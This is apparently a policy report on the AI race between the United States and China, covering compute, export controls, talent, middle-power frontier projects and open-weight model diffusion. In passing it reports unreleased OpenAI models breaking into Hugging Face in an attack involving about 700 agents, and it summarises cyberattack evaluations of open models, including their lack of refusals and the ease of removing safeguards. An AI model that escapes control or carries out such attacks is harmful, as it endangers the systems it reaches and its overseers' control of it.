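Delays before release affect the lag only if they differ between countries. If American companies held each new model for three months and Chinese companies held theirs for one, the real lag would be two months longer than the public one. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing in the United States could add about a month. Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how long they hold their models.

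Mythos Preview gives an idea of the size of the effect. Anthropic's staff could use a version from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement, according to the document the company published with the model. scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on Epoch AI's index. The best public model in late February scored 156.2. If the staff's version was as good as the one announced later, the real frontier was almost 5 points above the public one, or about four months of progress at the average pace. OpenAI released a model of similar strength, GPT-5.5 Pro, on 23 April, so the hidden lead lasted about two months.

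Counting Mythos Preview would have lengthened Kimi K3's lag much less, from 4.4 months to 4.7, because Anthropic's staff had a model above Kimi K3's level only nine days before GPT-5.4 Pro publicly passed that level. Unreleased models mostly affect how far China still has to go. scaling01 suspects that Kimi K3 seemed to catch up in July partly because American companies were holding back stronger models while the rules for releasing them were uncertain.

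Outsiders will tend to underestimate the American lead when companies hold back their best models for longer, and China's government will know less about what could escape from an American laboratory. One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so no public ranking could have shown China what it could do. A notification agreement would have to cover models from the day a company first runs them, which may be months before they appear in any public ranking.

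## Who has the computing power and how fast others could build it

Outsiders can count many of the chips that developers use to make AI models, even though they cannot test a model that hasn't been released. Chips pass through customs, and satellites can photograph the data centers that hold them. These counts give a rough idea of which countries could train a frontier model and how long the others would need to prepare.

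### Chips located, owned and rented

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's new AI compute has ended up in the United States, about 10 per cent in China and about 18 per cent in all other countries, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. This estimate counts chips by location, regardless of who owns them, and includes the chips that China makes itself.

The American share of new compute is growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data, puts it at 60 to 63 per cent each year from 2022 to 2024, 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China received 18 per cent of the chips by number, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

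China's share looks smaller still when compute is counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. It also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. These five companies have data centres in many countries, so they also own some of the compute outside the United States.

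Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates all the computing power they can use, measured in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100. One author added up the chips that China had bought, made, smuggled and rented. Another estimated the total from what Chinese developers need to train their models and serve their users. Both arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk is confident of the figure only to within a factor of ten, mainly because rented and smuggled chips are hard to trace.

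Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI made one estimate from reports of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and another from evidence of resale inside China, and the results overlapped. Trade records suggest that one smuggling route runs through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Inspectors who relied on official sales records could miss about a third of China's compute, which would be a serious problem for an agreement on limits.

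### Planned spending in 2026

Goldman Sachs projected that the same five American companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, about 7.5 times the roughly $102 billion projected for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*). Chinese spending is growing slightly faster, by more than 80 per cent a year compared with about 76 per cent, but at those rates it would take many decades to catch up.

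European plans are harder to compare because they cover several years and rely partly on money that governments and investors have yet to commit. In February 2025 the European Commission said it wanted to mobilise €200 billion for AI, with €20 billion of this set aside for a few "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Even if Europe had spent the full €200 billion in 2026, the five American companies would have spent more than three times as much.

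Chinese companies also get less computing for their money when they buy Chinese chips. Nvidia's B300 does about 3.4 times as many low-precision operations per dollar as Huawei's Ascend 950DT, if the Huawei chip costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes. The two chips can move about the same amount of data in and out of memory per dollar, which matters more than the number of operations for some of the work of answering users.

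### From money to a working cluster

A government with the money still needs chips, electricity, a building and people who can run the machine. It can work on all of these at once, so whichever takes longest determines the delay.

Chips are scarce even for American buyers. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, points out that every chip sold to China is one fewer for the United States and its allies. A government placing its first large order would compete with companies that spend more than $100 billion a year. How long it waited would depend on how much it offered and how Nvidia ranked its customers.

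The wait for electricity varies by country. Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028, according to Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. A developer there may therefore have enough chips but not enough electricity to run them.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images to date the construction of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first AI building was running 20 months later. Buildings on the campus take about two years on average from the start of work on the shell to nearly full operation. Epoch AI allows only three months of that for installing the servers.

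American builders have been faster. xAI got its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis running in about four months in 2024, the fastest of the sites that Epoch AI tracks. Moving into an empty factory saved much of the construction time. The fastest planned site with a gigawatt of power, several times what Horinger uses now, was scheduled to take 12 months.

The time needed to find good operators is harder to estimate. A government can hire a cloud company instead of training its own staff, but the quality of the engineers and software affects every later project. In a cluster of tens of thousands of chips, each chip spends part of its time waiting for data from the others. If poor management halves the useful output, every training run takes twice as long.

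The computing power needed to catch up also grows during construction. The record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If the trend continues, a state that takes 12 months to match today's largest data centre will find the record 3.3 times higher when it finishes. If it takes two years, the record will be 11 times higher.

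Renting avoids most of these delays. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that Asia now has surplus computing capacity because American rules have made it harder to rent chips to Chinese companies. A government that the United States trusts could probably rent some of that capacity much sooner than it could build its own.

### What China can buy, rent and make

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In 2023 it extended the controls to slower chips that Nvidia had designed to stay within the original limits, and in April 2025 to the weaker H20. In December 2025 President Trump partly reversed this policy, saying Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same computing speed as the H100 but more memory.

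*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, warned that exports of three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. They would also roughly double the compute that ChinaTalk estimates China can use. Sales on that scale look unlikely. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, said in May 2026 that the company had "really largely conceded" the Chinese market. Chinese regulators have also told new data-centre projects that receive state money to use only domestic chips, according to Heffernan, so China's shortage is partly its own government's choice.

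The US Commerce Department released a rule on 16 November 2026 to stop Chinese companies from getting around export controls by renting American chips abroad. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of compute. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts this threshold at about 750 H100s or H200s.

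The rule also covers access through intermediaries. It applies to chips already installed if the data centre later uses them for restricted customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report monthly. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) stresses that the rule requires licences and does not ban the chips, so its effect depends on how many licences the Commerce Department grants.

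At 40 per cent of full speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but only about five months for one the size of DeepSeek-R1's. The threshold blocks large training runs much more effectively than small ones. It applies to each data centre or group of linked centres, so a Chinese company might be able to rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites. Those chips would be awkward to use for a single large run but adequate for many experiments and for serving customers.

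China's own chips cannot yet fill the gap. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, while Nvidia will sell 5.9 million. Huawei's would have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s and Nvidia's that of 23 million, so Huawei's total would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. The Ascend 950, Huawei's most powerful chip, is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

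The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data quickly to the processor. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will have Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will use slower memory, and the remaining roughly 510,000 depend on foreign memory that Huawei has stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling ten times as much usable memory as China makes that year would raise that share to only 11 per cent.

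China has much more room to expand its electricity supply. It added over eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025, and Heffernan argues that energy will decide the contest. Cheap and plentiful power helps Huawei, which makes up for weak chips by linking more of them together. But Heffernan also estimates that the Huawei chips made since 2025 can use no more than about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity by the end of 2026. While chips are this scarce, more power stations will not produce much more AI. China's electricity advantage would matter a lot if it obtained millions more chips, because it could switch them on sooner than American companies.

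### Whether the controls slow Chinese models

IFP estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad, according to ChinaTalk. Based on how capabilities have improved with compute in the past, IFP calculates that this advantage should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. The measured lead is about seven months, and IFP attributes the difference to distillation.

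A sixteenfold compute ratio is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead in this calculation. If the new rule halved the compute available to Chinese developers, the expected lead would grow from 13 months to about 16, before accounting for any copying. If H200 sales doubled that compute, the lead would shrink to about ten months. These estimates are rough because they depend on the past relationship between compute and capability still holding, but even a large change in chip supply would probably move the lead by months rather than years.

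Export controls did not cause all of the difference in compute. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, so they would probably buy fewer chips than those two even without the controls. But a shortage of chips also limits how many customers they can serve, so the controls may explain some of the low revenue.

Zhipu's reported release delays are more direct evidence. But the November rule gives data centres that already serve Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence, so they have until February 2027. If the reports are right, some operators cut off customers early or were reacting to earlier pressure. Any effect of the rule should mostly come later.

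Several facts count against the claim that export controls have held China back much. Chinese models trailed by about as much in 2026 as in earlier years, despite four years of restrictions. Smugglers have supplied a large share of the country's chips. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips, so a complete ban on American chips would not necessarily stop the company. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. But it also says that they can train on Chinese chips at extra cost.

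The controls have probably added some months to the American lead. Chinese developers might have caught up without them, so a stable lag does not show that the controls have failed. But China has still built models a few months behind the frontier, and an agreement that relied on the controls to prevent this would be unsafe.

### What one European machine could train

Other countries face fewer restrictions than China but have much less compute. Jupiter, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, is among the largest public supercomputers in Europe. It has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining an ordinary processor with an AI processor of the same generation as the H100. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision that developers commonly use for training.

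Large training runs often achieve around 40 per cent of a machine's peak speed. The time Jupiter would need for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is therefore:

10²⁶ ÷ (24,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 1.04 × 10⁷ seconds, or about four months.

At 20 per cent it would need eight months. Scientists in many fields also use Jupiter, and they would have to give up their time on it.

Four months on one publicly owned machine could be enough to train a model of the size that leading companies now release. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. That total includes the reinforcement learning that follows the initial training, as backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Many of the models used far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI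 限速”倡议* (2026).

The disclosure covers most but not all Claude models. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, points out that the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded 10²⁶. But Anthropic says that some of the models below that threshold also advanced the frontier.

This is another problem for rules that identify dangerous models by training compute. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss some powerful models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Since June the company has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. Jupiter could reach that in 12 days, and the 10²⁴ ceiling in the MIRI researchers' draft treaty in 29 hours. backslashN worries that plans to monitor only the largest clusters will fail because smaller ones are already becoming dangerous.

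A government with enough chips would still need to know how to use them. Kaplan compares models by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning (lower is better). Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, yet their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. Much of the improvement came from what developers did after the initial training. McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so a newcomer might need several times as much compute to train an equally good model.

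Developers find these methods through experiments, which is where a large stock of chips makes the most difference. Epoch AI puts Horinger at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. If all three machines ran at 40 per cent of peak speed, they would compare as follows:

| Machine | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Such runs in a year |
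|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter, Germany | 24,000 | 4 months | 3 |
| Horinger, China | 81,000 | 5 weeks | 10 |
| Colossus 2, United States | 1.2 million | 2.5 days | 150 |

The figure for Horinger is probably too favourable, because Huawei's software is less mature and the chips are spread over several buildings. Even so, the table shows that training one model does not require a site like Colossus 2. The owner of such a site can try many methods, train several models and serve customers at the same time. A team with only Jupiter would have to choose its method largely in advance, and could lose a third of a year to a failed run.

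The need to serve users adds to the disadvantage. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025, two to three times the share located in China. They need much of it to answer users, whose payments help to fund the next model. A country with one large machine would have to stop serving users whenever it trained a model, or buy more chips without that income.

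A shortage of compute makes it very hard for a country to stay at the frontier, but it may not stop the country from training a single dangerous model. A group of middle powers would ease the shortage by pooling their machines, if they also had the researchers. Causing an incident also takes far less compute than running a commercial AI service, which has to answer millions of people. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

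## Whether researchers and joint projects could bring a third country to the frontier

Together, the countries outside the United States and China have enough good AI researchers to staff several frontier laboratories. But apart from Google DeepMind's staff in London, few of those researchers have worked on a frontier model.

### Where leading researchers work and move

The newest data come from NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, which accepted 5,823 papers in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* traced the careers of more than 10,000 of their authors. It found that 41 per cent worked in China, 34 per cent in the United States and the remaining quarter elsewhere. In 2022 China's share was 27 per cent and the United States' was 46 per cent.

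Counting conference papers is an imperfect way to judge who can build a frontier model, and it probably overstates China's ability. The Economist made a similar count and also put China first, but it points out that Chinese scientists often need such papers to win promotion, while many of the best American researchers work in companies that publish little.

The United States still keeps and attracts more researchers than any other country. By the Carnegie count, 89 per cent of researchers who took their first degree in the United States work there, compared with 77 per cent for South Korea, 69 per cent for China (up from 57 per cent in 2022) and 60 per cent for Europe. For every American-trained researcher in China, 30 Chinese-trained researchers work in the United States.

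Stanford HAI found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, which seems to contradict this. However, the survey measures net movement (arrivals minus departures), so a rise in departures would also lower the figure. Its data leave out China, the largest source of researchers. The American net gain averaged about 325 people a month at its peak in 2022 and 26 a month in 2025. The Carnegie study counts everyone who has moved since their first degree, including people who arrived decades ago, so a recent fall would barely change its results. EdexLive's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* likewise reports that experts caution that the effects of recent visa restrictions and research cuts may not show up yet.

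Even at a net inflow of 26 a month, the United States gained about 312 people in 2025, on top of the roughly 220,000 AI authors and inventors it already had. If the inflow stopped, its advantage would shrink slowly.

### How Chinese laboratories found their staff

China is the only country to have nearly caught up with the American frontier, so its laboratories show what kind of staff a newcomer needs. Researchers at the Hoover Institution (2026) traced the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could establish, 145 had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. The 80 who had studied or worked in the United States were the most cited group, and most of them are now in China.

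Even a few returning researchers can make a difference. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still in the United States and only ten had gone to Chinese institutions. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. The company's Kimi K3 was the best Chinese model in 2026. Yao Shunyu moved from OpenAI to Tencent, where he became chief AI scientist, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

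A third country could try to copy this combination of many home-trained engineers and a few leaders with foreign experience, but it would have far fewer engineers to choose from than China does.

### What frontier teams know and papers leave out

Developers publish less than they used to. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted in 2025, 80 came out without their training code, and developers no longer disclose how much data they used or how long training took for several of the largest. A newcomer has to work out for itself which data to use, how to fix a training run that goes wrong and how to improve the model afterwards. People who have done this before also know which promising ideas failed, which can save months of experiments.

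This knowledge spreads mostly when people change jobs. In *The Moonshot*, Anton Leicht (2026) calls hiring researchers from leading companies a more or less legal form of industrial espionage. He warns that it may soon become less effective because the companies increasingly keep their teams' work separate.

Some advantages stay with a company when its researchers leave. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, gives two examples. Companies with many users can train on records of how people use their models, and they can afford to buy exclusive rights to the best practice environments, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results.

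AI agents could make up for some of this missing experience, since they can write training code and run experiments around the clock. Leicht expects agents to outnumber humans at frontier developers by 2027. He proposes that a new project spend $3 billion on foreign agents in its first 18 months, until it has good ones of its own.

But the agents' owners may refuse to sell. According to Leicht, Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for frontier AI development. Governments can also block access. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts that when the American government cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

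Agents will therefore help newcomers most if the leaders sell their best ones promptly. If the leaders keep them for internal use, each improvement speeds up their own research first and the gap grows. The leaders seem more likely to keep them, because as agents become more useful for AI research, a company loses more of its advantage by selling them to a competitor.

### The standing of seven middle powers

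The table combines The Economist's count of lead authors at NeurIPS in 2025 with Stanford HAI's broader count of AI authors and inventors. The last column shows Stanford HAI's monthly averages multiplied by 12.

| Country | NeurIPS lead authors | AI authors and inventors | Net movement in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2,152 | not covered | not covered |
| United States | 1,810 | 220,520 | +312 |
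| South Korea | 244 | 5,960 | −21 |
| Britain | 230 | 34,370 | +62 |
| Canada | 140 | 31,450 | −85 |
| France | 103 | 18,820 | +1 |
| Japan | 76 | 6,280 | 0 |
| India | 28 | 50,460 | −203 |
| United Arab Emirates | 28 | 3,090 | +31 |

The two counts rank countries very differently. India ranks second to the United States on the broad count, yet it has as few lead authors as the United Arab Emirates. The lead-author count is probably the better guide for a frontier project, although it includes specialists in fields that have little to do with large models.

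**Britain** has the most relevant experience, because DeepMind's staff in London help to build Google's frontier models. But Google has owned DeepMind since 2014, and the British government cannot direct its research. No British-owned developer is close to the frontier. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) calls the failure to keep DeepMind British-owned a major strategic loss. If Britain tried to take DeepMind back, Google could keep the models and most of the computing power, and Britain would have to persuade the staff to stay. Britain's access to foreign models is also less secure than it was. The National's *As Trump’s America goes it alone on AI, middle powers must find* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld a new model from the British government's AI testers last summer, for the first time.

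**France** has Mistral, the strongest independent developer in any of the seven. Its Medium 3.5 was about 13 months behind the American frontier when it came out in April 2026. Mistral has since raised $3.5 billion for data centres, according to The National. Leicht's estimates imply that each advanced chip installed in a secure building costs nearly $100,000, so $3.5 billion would pay for around 36,000 chips. Brookings notes that Mistral is also moving into hosting other developers' models, and that it depends on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for money and customers.

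**South Korea** has the most lead authors outside the United States and China, and its university KAIST ranks third in the world in the Carnegie study for training top researchers. The government supports several groups of companies that compete to build a national model. Four Korean models from the first half of 2026 made Epoch AI's list of notable models, according to the country's science ministry. Brookings judges that they still fall short of the best American and Chinese systems. Like Japan and Europe, South Korea depends on American processors.

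**Japan** is developing models for robots and factories, rather than general frontier models, through its Noetra project, which has investment from 44 companies and organisations. The project plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips. Each chip should do more work than two H100s, but even if it only matched them, the cluster could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under two months at 40 per cent of full speed. Japan will therefore have enough computing power to train a large general model if it decides to, but few lead authors to work on one.

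**The United Arab Emirates** has money and energy but few researchers. It was the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre programme, and Chatham House says the country traded hopes of full independence for privileged access to American technology. A large data centre in Abu Dhabi shows that the Emirates can host frontier computing, but it doesn't give them control of the chips or the models that run there.

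**Canada** trained or employed many of the pioneers of modern AI, but more researchers are leaving than arriving. Its main developer, Cohere, bought Germany's Aleph Alpha in 2026. According to Leicht, neither company has come close to the frontier. The Canadian government seems to favor working with other countries, since its AI minister, Evan Solomon, called in October for like-minded countries to build AI together, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026).

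**India** has a very large AI workforce and the largest net outflow of AI workers in Stanford HAI's data. ThePrint reports that AI skills appear on Indian LinkedIn profiles three times as often as the global average. That should help Indian companies use AI, but no Indian institution is among the 30 that produce the most leading researchers.

None of the seven has the chips, the money and the experienced staff together. The best argument for a joint project is that all the countries outside the United States and China have about 1,800 lead authors between them, almost exactly as many as the United States.

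### Leicht's $500 billion design

Leicht proposes a coalition that starts with the EU, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later, but he thinks they depend too much on American security guarantees to be reliable founders. By The Economist's count, the founding group has nearly 780 lead authors, though Leicht would rather hire people who have already worked at frontier companies.

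The project would be run like a private company, with about seven founders, 150 senior researchers and 3,000 technical staff. It would absorb useful teams from Mistral, Cohere and others without preserving their structures, because he considers those companies an insufficient model. Each government would appoint a senior politician to deal with the project and keep officials out of its technical work. His budget covers four years:

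| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Compensation and subsidies to keep public support | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing companies | 25 |
| Temporary computing power | 25 |
| Energy | 13 |
| Foreign AI agents | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

The largest item would buy about three million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These are more powerful than H100s, so the project would have more computing power than ChinaTalk thinks all Chinese companies can use today. Leicht admits his figures could be well off and claims only that they are the right order of magnitude.

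The American government could stop the project by refusing to let Nvidia sell to it. Leicht answers that the coalition would threaten to withhold the Dutch machines and other supplies on which Nvidia depends, which would give Nvidia a reason to lobby for the sales. *Against Comparative Advantage* is more doubtful about such threats, because they work only if a country can endure American retaliation, including in trade and defence, and few middle powers can.

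Japan, South Korea and the EU already face American pressure over which AI initiatives they join. All three belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains. The State Department says members cannot be trusted partners while they take part in initiatives with "a competing vision", according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*. The statement is aimed at a Chinese-led organisation, but Brookings warns that a draft letter on the subject is worded broadly enough to cover an independent project by middle powers.

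Leicht does not expect governments to attempt any of this. He set out the full cost partly to show how far current plans fall short of it. In July 2026, for example, the European Commission invited bids for up to seven gigafactories, with as much as €10 billion in public money. If each had 100,000 chips, the seven together would have less than a quarter of the chips Leicht thinks the project needs.

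### Sharing the cost of training

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, describes a cheaper plan in which countries would train a model together and each could run its own copies at home. It compares training a model to writing a book and running the model to printing copies. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so countries would save a lot by sharing that cost. Running the model at home would let each country keep its sensitive data to itself.

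The essay cites the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as evidence that European countries can manage large technical projects together. Airbus is the better comparison because it had to catch a commercial rival. But its competitors released a new aircraft every several years, while a frontier model may be ahead for three months.

Some of the essay's other evidence is weaker than it looks. Its count of 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers who come from or work in countries other than the United States and China includes people who left for California long ago and would have to be persuaded to return. The essay also predicted five gigafactories by 2027, but the Commission did not open bidding until July 2026. The sharing argument is sound for a single training run, but Leicht's budget suggests that experiments, staff and AI agents now account for much of the cost of staying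 at the frontier.

### The lesson of South Korean steel

A state might also enter late and succeed against expert advice. In 1969 the World Bank concluded that South Korea had no comparative advantage in steel, because it lacked iron ore, skilled workers and a large home market. The American Export-Import Bank then refused a loan to the steelmaker POSCO. South Korea built a steel plant anyway, and by 1981 the World Bank was calling POSCO the most efficient steel producer in the world. *Against Comparative Advantage* uses the case to argue that countries can create an advantage by investing before they have one.

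POSCO could take 12 years to catch up because steelmaking changed slowly. If an AI developer took 12 years to match today's best models, its own would by then be too outdated to sell. POSCO could also make money from ordinary steel while it improved, but a developer with a second-rate general model has to compete with Chinese models that anyone can download for free.

The essay accepts much of this. It recommends that governments build a national model as a fallback in case the United States restricts access, while continuing to buy American AI. Leicht objects that such a model would be of little use. If access stays open, countries can buy something better, and if the United States cuts off access to frontier models, the fallback will be too weak to matter. His objection assumes that access is all or nothing, but governments and companies can also impose delays, quotas or limits on particular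 uses. A decent national model would then be worth having and would give the country more bargaining power, though it would not make the country a frontier developer.

### The case for specialising or choosing a partner

Chatham House thinks the EU "will not become a frontier AI leader" and sets out four alternatives for middle powers. They can specialise in something the leaders need, as the Netherlands does with ASML, or align themselves with one leader, as the Emirates have done. They can also pool resources to bargain together, or hedge by combining technology from several countries, roughly as Japan does. Each option has drawbacks. Alignment, for example, gives quick access to the best models but leaves a country exposed if its partner's priorities change.

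Brookings recommends that middle powers concentrate on AI for industry and infrastructure, where they have good manufacturers and valuable operating data. China is already strong in this field and accounted for 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Brookings therefore suggests targeting hospitals, power grids, ports and other places where customers care more about who controls a system than about its price.

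Specialising is more realistic than a frontier project, but not obviously cheaper. Brookings estimates that a credible effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, close to Leicht's figure, and accepts that existing European and national funds could provide only tens of billions. The main advantage of specialising is that partial success is still useful. With half the money, a specialised effort might produce good software for power grids, while Leicht's project would probably produce another company like Mistral.

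### A date for the third entrant

A third entrant here means a developer outside American and Chinese control whose best model matches the best public American one. As of December 2026, no coalition has committed the money to build such a model, so any estimate of when one could appear has to count from a political decision to fund it.

| Stage | Faster case | Slower case |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement and funding | 6 months | 17 months |
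| Launch to frontier model | 24 months | 36 months |
| Arrival | Mid-2029 | Spring 2031 |

Six months would be extremely fast for several governments. The slower figure is the time the EU took from announcing its gigafactory plan to inviting bids. Leicht thinks a well-funded project could deploy a frontier model within about two years of its launch. As a rough check, Moonshot took about three years to come within five months of the frontier, with fewer chips but in a country with many more AI engineers.

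Both cases assume that the United States allows the chip sales, that the project can rent computing power while it builds its own, and that it recruits experienced people from frontier companies.

They also require it to improve much faster than the leaders. A developer that starts L months behind must make T + L months of progress, measured at the leaders' pace, to catch up in T months. If the project started 13 months behind, as Mistral is, catching up in 24 months would take 37 months of progress, or about one and a half times the leaders' pace. If AI agents doubled the leaders' pace, the project would have to improve at about two and a half times the leaders' original pace.

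The earliest a third country could plausibly reach the frontier is therefore mid-2029. Probably none will have done so by then, because governments show no sign of spending on this scale and the leaders are speeding up.

A few events could bring a third country to the frontier sooner. Another sudden loss of access to American models might persuade governments to fund the effort, and stricter American visa rules could lead experienced researchers to move to their countries. A halt in the United States and China would help most, because the frontier would stop advancing. Mistral would then need to make only as much progress as the frontier used to make in 13 months, though with its present resources this would probably take longer. An agreement that limited only the United States and China would therefore make a third entrant more likely.

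American restrictions on chips or AI agents would delay the project, as would the withdrawal of a major member. A total ban on chip sales could rule it out for many years.

Other countries will reach today's level of capability well before they reach the frontier. If Mistral stays 13 months behind, it will match the best public American models of December 2026 by about January 2028. For dangers that begin at a fixed level of capability, that date matters more than 2029.

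## How open models and copying spread capability beyond the leading states

Mistral could match today's best American models by about January 2028, but people in most countries will probably be able to download a model that good by the middle of 2027. The 2027 date assumes that Chinese developers stay four to seven months behind the frontier and keep publishing their models' weights. A serious AI incident can therefore begin in a country that has no frontier developer.

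Capability can spread in three ways. Developers publish weights, competitors distil models they can only query, and thieves could copy a company's secret weights.

| Route | What the recipient gets | What the recipient still lacks | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | The complete model, free to alter | Training data and methods | Four to seven months behind the best closed models |
| Distillation | Material for teaching its own model selected skills | The original model, and any model still unreleased | One to two months after the original's release, in two alleged cases |
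| Theft of weights | The complete model, perhaps before its release | Training data and methods | Hours or days |

### What a downloaded model can do

The Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and released its 320 billion parameters under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 320 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so four can store the model, and a standard server with eight can run it. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2025. Kimi K3 is nearly nine times as large and would need at least 35 H100s. Many users don't need their own chips, because hosting companies such as Fireworks and Together run Chinese open-weight models for customers. Epoch AI has tested several models through such companies.

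The security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, and refused none of the tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In a separate assessment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten. The tests differed, but the best closed model was clearly still well ahead.

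Other tests show a smaller gap. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag of six to seven months on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. On either estimate, defenders have less than a year between when a hacking skill first appears in a closed model and when it appears in one that anybody can download.

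The developer's safeguards do little to lengthen that time, since downloaders can get around them, as CAISI noted when it tested the earlier GLM-5.2. Downloaders cannot easily build the next model, which is a serious handicap for a government that wants its own AI industry, but criminals may need only the model they already have.

### Foreign use and misuse

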